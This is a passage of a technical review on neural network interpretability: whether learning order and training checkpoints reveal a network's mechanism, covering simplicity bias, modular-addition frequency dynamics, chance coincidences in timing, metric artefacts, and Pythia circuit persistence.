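If two modes with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the network learns half of the strong mode by time 1.04τ and half of the weak one by 3.45τ. At time 2τ it has learned more than 99.9% of the strong mode and about 5% of the weak one, so a checkpoint saved then would seem to contain only the strong mode. Simulated networks that started from small random weights closely followed the predicted curves. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear network's match probably depends on the problem.

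Here the order in which the network learns the two modes sometimes indicates what it contains after training. If the hidden layer can represent only one mode, the trained network contains the strong one. If it can represent both, the trained network contains both, and knowing which it learned first doesn't help determine what it contains.

The amount u is the product of a first-layer weight a and a second-layer weight b, so any pair whose product is s gives the same output. Training keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights also determine which of these pairs the network ends with. For the mode of strength 4, a network that starts with a and b almost equal ends near a = 2 and b = 2, not at a = 4 and b = 1.

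### Simple statistics before complex ones

Nonlinear networks show a related order. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), by Refinetti and colleagues, found that image classifiers first use differences between the average images of the classes. They then use covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and later use more complex statistics.

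Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested their checkpoints on artificial ones. Some test images had the same averages and covariances as a real class but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, those based on a set of small colour photographs look nothing like the classes they represent. The networks classified such images well early in training but later lost this ability. In another test, the researchers gave images from one class the pixel statistics of another, so that a photograph of a Pekinese dog took on the colours of goldfish pictures. Between about step 16 and step 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign the edited images to the class that had supplied the colours.

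Belrose and colleagues also proved that the frequencies of short word sequences are statistics of the same kind. If each token is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, the average of the "blue" entry over many positions is how often "blue" occurs. The average product of the "blue" entry at one position and the "door" entry at the next is how often "blue door" occurs. Single-token frequencies (unigrams) are therefore averages, and two-token frequencies (bigrams) depend on pairs of entries, as covariances do.

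Language models' predictions resemble unigram frequencies very early in training, then bigram frequencies, then three-token frequencies, according to work that Biderman and colleagues review. When Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints on text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies alone, the loss fell, rose, and then fell again to a new low over training. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, since a model can learn from the prompt that the text follows a simple rule.

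The models keep their bigram predictions after they learn more complex ones. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched language models for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights, apart from a few kinds left in place, are set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they found such a subnetwork using 0.17% of the weights they searched. Its loss on each token correlated at 0.959 with that of a true bigram model. These subnetworks lay mostly in the first MLP block, and ablating them severely damaged the full model's performance.

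Bigram subnetworks were still present long after the model's own predictions had moved away from bigrams. Subnetworks of a fixed size reproduced bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model had been closest to bigrams. By the end of training, the correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights had fallen slightly, from 0.949 to 0.919. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may have reused some of the weights for finer predictions. Their search can also find weaker bigram subnetworks in a model with random weights, so finding one isn't enough to show that the model uses it, and the ablations are better evidence.

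A third regularity, called spectral bias, is that networks learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary quickly. Biderman and colleagues point out that this differs from learning simple statistics first, because spectral bias concerns the function the network learns, while the statistics are properties of the data. They suggest that both might come from a bias toward common patterns, if those patterns in natural data happen to be smooth and easy to describe.

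### Turning the order into a prior

Our prior odds on which mechanism a network contains should reflect what training usually produces. If 90 out of 100 similar networks use mechanism A and 10 use mechanism B, we should start at 9 to 1 in favour of A before examining the network.

The odds that a trained network contains a mechanism depend on how often networks end with it, not how often they learn it first. If 100 networks all learn A first and 80 later replace it with B, the odds are 4 to 1 that a final network contains B. In both the character task and grokking, networks ended with a different strategy from the one they learned first. The early mechanism can also survive as part of the final one, as the bigram subnetworks do.

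The amount of training data changes the odds as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the data as briefly as possible. The total cost is

bits needed to state the rule + n × bits needed to correct the rule on each example,

where n is the number of examples. As in the Bayesian trade-off between loss and LLC, a simple shortcut wins when there are few examples and a more complex but more accurate rule wins when there are many. More data can therefore rule out a shortcut, but it can also make a complex and unreliable cue worth learning, in which case less data would be safer. A prior measured on networks trained with one amount of data may be wrong for another.

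Counting how often training produces mechanism A is also circular, because researchers have to recognise A in other finished networks. If their tests can't distinguish A from B in those networks, the count is unreliable. Researchers can avoid this problem if they can calculate the prior from the data, the architecture and the starting weights instead.

### A simple solution that delays the right one

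*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studied a task with a known correct answer. Each training sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one, so the model had to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

Take the sequence A B A B A B A. Counting single tokens gives four As and three Bs, so A looks slightly more likely to come next. Counting pairs shows that B has followed A three times out of three. With two possible tokens, the best estimate that B comes next is

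(times B followed A + 1) / (times anything followed A + 2) = 4/5.

Two-layer attention-only transformers learned in three stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from single-token counts, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to pair counts. One-layer models never made this last switch. The final two-layer models used the usual induction circuit, but Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head because it estimates probabilities instead of copying one token.

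To test whether the single-token stage was a step toward the final solution, the researchers trained models on chains in which single-token counts carry no information. These models learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Changing the chains may also have changed how clearly they show pair statistics, so the comparison alone doesn't establish why the models learned faster.

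An analysis of a simplified model supports the idea that the single-token solution interferes with learning. The model's first layer has a list of numbers that sets how far back to look, and its second layer has a table that sets which tokens to match. The first training step pushes the table in the right direction but pushes the list mainly toward the current token. When the list favours the current token and the table still treats all tokens alike, the model implements the single-token solution. The list favours looking one token back only after the second step. On chains without single-token information, the strong push toward the current token disappears.

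The same analysis predicted that, as a by-product of learning the solution, the first layer comes to favour attending three, five or seven tokens back, although only attending one token back helps. Real transformers showed this pattern too. Someone who saw it in a checkpoint might wrongly conclude that it serves a purpose.

When the next token in a chain depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer learned to use the statistics of single tokens, then pairs, then triples. Models with one head followed the same order but never did better than pairs, so how far a model got depended on its architecture.

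### Deriving the winning frequencies for modular addition

Networks that learn modular addition with the Fourier algorithm use different frequencies depending on their random seed. In 2026, two groups tried to derive these frequencies from the equations of training.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the waves inside each neuron of a two-layer network. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of every frequency. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be their misalignment, which is zero when the phase of the output wave is twice that of the input wave. While the weights are small, they change at approximately these rates:

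rate of change of α = 2p × α × β × cos D

rate of change of β = p × α² × cos D,

where p is the modulus. Larger waves grow faster, and so do better aligned ones. If two frequencies start at the same size, one with D = 60° initially grows half as fast as one with D = 0, since cos 60° is ½. Beyond 90° a wave shrinks at first. Training also reduces the misalignment, and it does so faster for larger waves, so an early lead tends to widen. He, Wang and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron.

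In experiments with modulus 23, each of the 512 neurons ended with one main frequency, typically one that had started out relatively large and well aligned. The proof assumes small starting weights, training on the full table of sums, and neurons that square their input. The experiments instead used ordinary neurons that output zero for negative inputs, which also developed small waves at multiples of the main frequency.

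In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues object that this analysis assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights. They instead derive the waves from the training data. If the first input is fixed at 3, the answer is the second input moved three places around the circle, and any other fixed first input gives another such shift. Waves are the patterns that every shift leaves unchanged apart from their phase, so while the weights are small, each wave in a neuron grows almost independently of the others. Weight decay shrinks all the waves, so neurons whose waves grow too slowly fade to nearly zero.

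To test the derivation, they ran their simplified equations and real training from the same starting weights, using modulus 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. With modulus 7 there are only three distinct frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The derivation also gives a prediction for a different task, combining two numbers from 0 to 63 by applying XOR to their binary digits. For example, 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). The waves for this task should be patterns of +1 and −1, with the sign depending on whether a chosen group of digits contains an even number of 1s. After training, the neurons with large weights had each concentrated on a single pattern of this kind, as predicted.

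These are the strongest examples of a prior for what training will produce, because nobody has to identify the mechanism in other networks first. But they help little in identifying the final network's mechanism, since researchers can read a neuron's frequency directly from its final weights. They also mostly predict each neuron's frequency, not the network's algorithm. In a network with 512 neurons and 11 distinct frequencies, every frequency appeared in at least one neuron.

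One result in the calculations by He, Wang and colleagues does bear on the choice between algorithms. A neuron contributes only weakly to the right answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on its circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. But this follows from the architecture, which adds the two inputs before the nonlinear step, so one can predict it without checkpoints.

The prior also depends on how researchers train the network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with equalised learning signals relied on more frequencies than ordinarily trained networks. Both derivations concern the early stage of training, when weights are small, and Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

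### Whether "simple" can be fixed in advance

For linear networks, researchers can rank the modes before training by calculating their strengths. In other networks, the ranking often depends on which definition of simplicity researchers choose.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, report a learning order that looks like the reverse of simple-first. Every sentence in their artificial language contains a word from each of four broad categories, in a fixed order. Most categories split into smaller ones, and a word from one small category can be followed only by words from a matching one. Linguists disagree about whether children start with broad rules and then restrict them, or start with specific phrases and then generalise.

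The transformers learned the broad rules first. One model had separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the smallest by 134,000. Another 100 models with different random seeds learned them in the same order. Early on, a model often gave a higher probability to a word from the right broad category but the wrong small one than to a word that had appeared in that position in training.

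This order conflicts with simplicity bias only if specific patterns are the simple ones. It is the order we would expect from how much each step improves prediction. The vocabulary has about 170 words, so narrowing the next word to a broad category of 40 lowers the loss by about 1.4 nats. Each later step, from 40 words to 20 and from 20 to 10, lowers it by 0.7. Under Saxe and colleagues' equation, networks also learn strong, broad distinctions before finer ones.

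The design may also have favoured broad rules. The language contained every permitted combination of words exactly once, apart from the extra word added at the start or end, so it had no common phrases that a model could learn first. Each model had only one attention head and four numbers to represent each word, which limits its capacity for fine distinctions. The researchers say they are certain that language models can't begin by learning how fragments combine into words. That claim goes beyond this evidence and fits poorly with the early learning of bigrams in models trained on real text.

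The rule that networks learn low frequencies first does not clearly apply to modular addition. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant, modulo a prime, relabels the numbers without changing the addition table, but it can turn any frequency into any other. If a network starts with no information about the order of the numbers, frequency 1 is therefore no simpler for it than frequency 41, and the random starting weights determine which it learns first.

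A network can also make faster progress on random data than on a rule. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave some sums random labels, the loss on those examples fell faster at first than the loss on correct ones. In correct addition, two different sums with the same first number never have the same answer, but random labels can give them the same one. With 10% wrong labels, a mislabelled example shares its label and one of its inputs with about two other examples on average, and a correct one with about 0.2. The early progress comes from these coincidences, as we would expect if training favours whatever the data reinforces most often. The rule has a short description, but that doesn't help the network until it has begun to find the rule.

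Researchers disagree about what makes a function simple. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), by Kalimeris and colleagues, found that classifiers begin by learning something close to a linear function, but left open which measure of complexity increases after that. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes one account in which transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data, and another in which they favour functions whose output rarely changes when one input does. These accounts can rank the same rule differently. For example, a short program can check whether a binary string has an even number of 1s, but changing any digit changes the answer. The same paper lists evidence that the bias towards simplicity varies with the activation function, the architecture and the size of the starting weights. According to *Sometimes less is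 more* (2026), this bias is so strong in transformers that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which the models fail to learn.

### Predictions to record before training

Researchers could test whether learning order helps identify a network's algorithm on the bracket task, where one candidate algorithm checks nesting and the other only counts. Before training, they would rank the two algorithms by several definitions of simplicity, such as program length and sensitivity to single changes in the input. They would then train many networks with different amounts of data and different architectures, and record which algorithm each one learned first and which it ended with. A definition would be useful if it predicted the final algorithm in setups that were not used to choose the definition. A harder test is whether combining the definition's prediction with a small number of ablations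 identifies the final algorithm more often than the ablations alone.

For modular addition, the obvious next step is a modulus of 113, which has 56 possible frequencies, so a random guess at a neuron's frequency would be right less than 2% of the time. Researchers would predict each neuron's frequency from its starting weights and record the prediction, then train on part of the addition table with weight decay, as in the usual grokking experiments. Wrong predictions would show how soon the equations for early training stop describing what happens.

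The abstract-first result needs to be tested with a larger model and a language that includes some very common phrases. If the model learned those phrases before the broad categories, frequency would explain the order better than abstraction does. If it still learned the categories first, researchers would have a reason to expect broad rules in early checkpoints of language models, but they would have to test whether the final model kept those rules.

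## How timing and measurement can mislead

Arguments from training history, including those from learning order, depend on dates, such as the training step at which a structure formed or an ability appeared. Errors in these dates, or in how researchers compare them, can affect such arguments about any mechanism.

### How often unrelated changes coincide

Suppose a researcher has 15 evenly spaced checkpoints, about as many as Olsson and colleagues had for each of their large models. These divide training into 14 intervals. A behaviour improves abruptly in one of them. An unrelated structure also changes abruptly once, and is equally likely to do so in any interval. The chance that both changes fall in the same interval is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

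Researchers seldom measure only one structure, though. If they measure ten unrelated ones, and the timing of each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one coincides with the behaviour is

1 − (13/14)^10 = 0.52.

With 200 checkpoints there are 199 intervals, and the chance falls to 1 − (198/199)^10, or about 5%.

| Unrelated structures measured | 15 checkpoints | 200 checkpoints |
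|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 40% |

A hundred candidates is a realistic number, since a one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 128 attention heads.

Suppose the structure that produces a behaviour has a 0.9 probability of changing in the same interval as the behaviour, and an unrelated structure has a 1/14 probability. If the researcher names one structure in advance and it changes in that interval, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ (1/14), or about 13. If the researcher instead searches ten structures after seeing the curves and reports any that match, there is a match 95% of the time when one of the ten is responsible and 52% of the time when none is, so the ratio is only about 1.8.

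The calculation assumes that unrelated changes are spread evenly over the intervals, but many structures form early in training. If each of the ten unrelated structures had a 30% chance of changing in the early interval when the behaviour improved, the chance of at least one match would be 97%.

Real checkpoints are also unevenly spaced. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used checkpoints from steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, with closer spacing early on because models change fastest then. The first interval covers 250 steps and the second covers 900, so they are not equally likely to contain a change. The study assigns each change to one checkpoint, although the change could have begun at any step after the previous checkpoint.

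The other assumption is that the structures change independently. If all ten change together for a single reason, such as a drop in the learning rate, they count as one structure, and the chance of an accidental match falls back to 7%. But if the behaviour responds to the same cause, a match is almost certain, and extra checkpoints don't make it less likely. Repeating the run with other random seeds may not help either, because the misleading match will probably recur. According to the evidence that Barez and colleagues review, abilities generally emerge at similar stages in runs that differ only in their seed.

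A real mechanism may form some time before the behaviour, as syntactic attention did in BERT, so with closely spaced checkpoints, such as 200 over training, the two changes could easily fall in different intervals. A researcher might therefore count a structure as a match if it changed in the same interval as the behaviour or any of the ten before it. For a behaviour that improves in the middle of training, this raises from 5% to 43% the chance that at least one of ten structures matches by accident. Before looking at the data, researchers should decide how long a delay to allow between the two changes.

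Researchers can also measure how often chance produces a given delay. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small language models and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They divided pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences into two groups, according to whether the key phrase of either sentence had appeared word for word in the training text. In their main model, accuracy reached 80% on the pairs with a phrase from the training text before it did on the others. To check whether chance could explain the delay, they split the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size, and measured the delay each time. For example, if 12 of the random splits had shown a delay at least as long as the real one, the p-value would have been (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 0.013.

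The delay passed this test in at least two of three training runs for five of the six kinds of grammar they tried. The sixth had no delay, and they left it out of their main analysis. This is good evidence that the two groups really differ, but a random split can't show why. Phrases that appear word for word in the training text probably contain words that are more common, which could by itself make them easier to learn.

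### Jumps created by the metric

An abrupt change in a score doesn't always mean that the network changed abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. The same argument applies to a single model during training.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the test marks an answer correct only when every token is right, accuracy is p^10.

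| Probability that each token is right | Answers with all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The model improves by the same amount in each row. The last column falls steadily, but accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability.

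The choice of metric also changes when an ability appears to jump. If p, the probability of getting each token right, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, accuracy reaches 50% at step 5,000 on one-token answers and at about step 9,300 on ten-token answers. An attention head that formed at step 9,000 would look connected to the ability only if we measured the ability on ten-token answers.

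Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how ability is measured. They first gave arithmetic problems to models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden improvement with size became gradual. When they kept the strict metric but used more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the sudden abilities that other researchers had listed appeared under two metrics, both of which score an answer as right or wrong. Schaeffer's team also trained image-compressing networks that improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the team counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

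Schaeffer and colleagues say that their results don't rule out real jumps, and one of their criteria for detecting sudden improvement seems too strict. They divided the total improvement by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, which is below the threshold despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

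Later work found changes that still appear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The average probability the models gave to the right option, which is a continuous metric, also stayed flat until that point.

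A third metric, the Brier score, was already improving before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives 0.25 to the right option and 0.75 to one wrong option scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. If it then gives 0.25 to each of the four options, its score improves to 0.75, even though the right option is no more probable than before. Even a continuous metric can therefore improve for a reason unrelated to the ability, and Du and colleagues are right to discount this early improvement.

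Their result is better evidence for a threshold than for a jump, because performance rose gradually once it began to improve. Four of their twelve tasks, including maths problems and exams in Chinese, had a threshold near the same loss. If a structure formed at that point, we couldn't tell from its timing which of the four abilities depended on it.

Continuous measures in smaller models give similar evidence. Muckatira and colleagues found that, for most kinds of grammar, the number of bits a model needed to encode the unfamiliar phrases fell mostly during the delay. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. However, measures of the same text are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures.

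### Abrupt changes hidden by the average

A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out abrupt changes during training. If a model learned 1,000 skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each lowered the average loss by 0.001, the curve would still look smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such changes, called POLCA. It splits the loss by example, since different examples need different skills, and by direction of movement in the weights, since one example may need several skills. The method works as follows:

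1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and keep those along which the average loss falls over the whole of training.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much the weights' movement in that direction changed the example's loss between checkpoints. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
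3. Add up these changes over training to get a curve for each example and direction.
4. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

If an example's loss has a slope of −2 in one direction and +1 in another, moving the weights 0.03 in the first direction lowers the loss by 0.06, and moving them 0.05 in the second raises it by 0.05. The loss falls by only 0.01 overall, which hides the two larger changes.

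Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer (thousands, hundreds, tens and units) but not the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, 51% of the examples involved a carry, barely more than the 45% expected by chance for carries into the tens digit. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%.

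A group counted as having a "hidden breakthrough" if its curves accelerated most, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened. This was true of 35.5% of POLCA's groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

These comparisons favour POLCA somewhat. It forms a separate set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, so it has many more chances to produce one nearly pure group. With random directions, the best group still reached 90%, but only 3% of groups had hidden breakthroughs, so the choice of direction does matter for finding late changes. The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. Even a gentle curve has a point where it accelerates most, so the 35.5% reflects when the groups changed fastest but not how abruptly.

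In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions the researchers kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. An automatic grammar tagger produced the labels, and the researchers refined them by hand. They didn't intervene on the directions, so the groups suggest skills without showing which mechanisms produce them.

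Barez and colleagues describe a study of a million tokens in five training runs, in which the loss on individual tokens rose or fell suddenly at points that recurred across runs. If hidden changes are this common, a researcher can find one near the time almost any behaviour appears. Tools that reveal these changes therefore make coincidental matches more likely, unless the researcher narrows down the candidates in advance.

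### Following one feature through training

To tell when a feature formed, researchers have to recognise it at different checkpoints. A feature is usually a direction in a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature at one checkpoint doesn't automatically correspond to one at another, because the network may have changed how it represents information.

A layer with two activations might represent past tense along the direction (1, 0) at step 10,000. If training has rotated the layer's activations by 60 degrees by step 20,000, and later layers have adjusted to match, past tense now lies along (0.5, 0.87). A researcher who still measures along (1, 0) will find half the signal and may conclude that the feature is fading, although the network computes exactly what it did before. After a 90-degree rotation, the researcher would find no signal along (1, 0).

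The opposite error is also possible. A researcher who finds a direction in the final network and measures it at earlier checkpoints may conclude that a feature is forming when an existing one is only rotating into its final direction. Barez and colleagues report that features continue to drift after their meaning has settled. Progress measures derived from the final network can have this problem in addition to being circular.

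One remedy is to define a structure by what it does. The prefix-matching score for induction heads depends on which token a head attends to, so it means the same thing at every checkpoint. But the head that performs induction may change, so researchers should score every head at each checkpoint instead of following one. For features, they can run the same text through two checkpoints and match features that respond to the same words.

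Matching features across checkpoints requires a control for instability in the method used to find them. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders, which they train separately from the network. Biderman and colleagues note that autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. If researchers train one autoencoder on each of two checkpoints, some features will therefore differ even if the network hasn't changed. Training two autoencoders from different random weights on the same checkpoint shows how much difference to expect from the starting weights alone.

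### What an untrained network already shows

A structure counts as a product of training only if the same measurement wouldn't find it without training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models, on the models before training, and on models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

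To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of what activates it, then judge from the explanation whether the tokens marked in new examples activated it. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance only in a control where each token got a new random input vector every time it appeared. The researchers suggest that the text itself has a structure that random weights preserve or even amplify.

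In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores don't show what training adds, not that autoencoders miss it.

The models whose weights were replaced with random ones resembled the trained models more closely than the models from before training did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. The first checkpoint is therefore also too easy a comparison. A stricter test would randomise the weights at every checkpoint, keeping their mean and variance, and count only what the real network shows beyond its randomised version.

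A sparse autoencoder can also score well when parts of it have had little or no training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did as well when the researchers used features to edit a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. A feature that appears at some checkpoint with a convincing description may therefore be weak evidence of the network's mechanism.

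### A test that avoids these errors

The two induction circuits that Olsson and colleagues described would make a good test case. Both copy the same token, but the early heads attend to the previous token in the first circuit and to the earlier copy of the current token in the second. Researchers can score both kinds of attention at any checkpoint using repeated random sequences.

They would begin with a pilot run to find roughly when copying develops, then save about 200 checkpoints in each new run, mostly around that time. Before examining these checkpoints, they would write down which score should rise under each circuit, how long before copying it should rise, and how likely the same rise would be if the network contained the other circuit. Biderman and colleagues give an example of such a prediction. In 1862 Darwin saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted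 that a moth with a tongue to match must exist. Naturalists found it decades later.

The researchers would measure both circuits at every checkpoint, along with ten kinds of head that belong to neither, such as heads that attend to punctuation. The number of unrelated heads that change at the same time as copying would directly estimate how often coincidences happen. To measure the behaviour, they would record both accuracy and the probability of the right token, so that a jump in accuracy alone wouldn't count. They would also recompute the scores with randomised weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends checking that a sudden ability survives changes of metric, data and prompt.

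A structure and a behaviour can appear together by coincidence across seeds, so some of the runs should use text in which pairs of tokens repeat less reliably. This should delay copying. The circuit responsible for copying should then form later too, while a structure that only happened to form at the same time may still form when it did before.

The intervention would start from a checkpoint shortly before copying develops. The researchers would train three groups of networks from that checkpoint, with several runs in each. They would block early heads from attending to the previous token in the first group, to earlier occurrences of the current token in the second, and to the token three places back in the third, as a control. If the network is building the first circuit, only the first kind of blocking should delay copying much, though the network might eventually build the second circuit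 instead. If previous-token attention rises at the expected time in every normal run but blocking it doesn't delay copying, the timing was a coincidence or had a shared cause, and the researchers should stop treating it as evidence for the first circuit.

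## Evidence from the checkpoints of larger language models

Researchers can save 200 checkpoints around the moment a mechanism forms in a small transformer they train, and repeat the run with as many seeds as their budget allows. When they study a larger language model, they have to work with whatever its developer released, and most developers release only the final weights.

### Who has the checkpoints

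Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, counted the checkpoints that outside researchers can get. These are some of their counts:

| Model family | Parameters | Checkpoints from during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model |
| GPT-2 models retrained at Stanford | 124 and 355 million | 609 |
| Amber | 7 billion | 360 |
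| BLOOM | 176 billion | 21 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | about 1,454 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 and 13 billion | about 964 |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | On request, for selected researchers |
| Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 405 billion | None |

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters and checkpoints from each stage of training. PolyPythias extends Pythia with nine more random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The larger Pythia models have only one seed each, so nobody can tell which details of their training history would recur with another seed.

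The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints are much better for following slow changes than for dating early, abrupt ones, because of when they were saved. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pythia's developers saved each model at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls in the window where Olsson and colleagues saw the jump in in-context learning, and OLMo's first checkpoint comes near the end of that window.

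### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges and colleagues used Pythia to ask whether a circuit found in a finished model also describes the model earlier in training. They studied four simple tasks, and one of them in detail, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the final version of the 160-million-parameter model, they found a circuit with three steps:

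1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer the next group away from John, the subject of the sentence.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads help by lowering the probability of the repeated name.

They then turned each step into a number that they could compute at any checkpoint. For the second step, it was

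share = (damage from ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name-mover heads) ÷ (damage from ablating all earlier heads' input to them),

where the damage is the fall in the model's preference for Mary over John. If the first ablation lowers the preference by 3 and the second by 4, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of what the name-mover heads receive.

Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly steady until the end of training, at 300 billion tokens. They were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same held in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

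The heads that carried out the tasks did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, relies partly on successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence. The main successor head lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

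This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, because the shares would have fallen if the model had switched to a very different one. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is the correct account of what the model does. Tigges and colleagues took the algorithm from the final model and had no rival to compare it with, and when the share is just above 50%, heads outside the account produce almost half of the effect.

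They also argue that these heads are responsible for the model's ability because the heads formed as the ability appeared or just before. But the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, and several kinds of head formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so the timing adds little to the evidence from the ablations. The similar timing in models of different sizes doesn't count as a separate confirmation for each model, because all the Pythia models learned from the same data.

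### Choosing a level of description

In the 160-million-parameter model, a particular head in layer 4 copied the right name at 20 billion tokens but not at 40 billion. At both checkpoints, some heads copied the name that earlier heads had not ruled out. Biderman and colleagues conclude that an explanation that names a particular neuron is at the wrong level, because it describes a detail of the implementation. They want theories of mechanisms to use descriptions that stay the same when such details change.

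This would make non-identifiability less of a problem in language models. The circuits found in Makou and colleagues' repeated searches differed mostly in where the mechanism was, while the algorithm looked the same each time. If the location changes during training anyway, a researcher who wants to know the algorithm loses little by being unable to identify the location.

Someone who wants to edit or monitor the finished model has to know which heads perform the task now. Both descriptions can be true of the same checkpoint.

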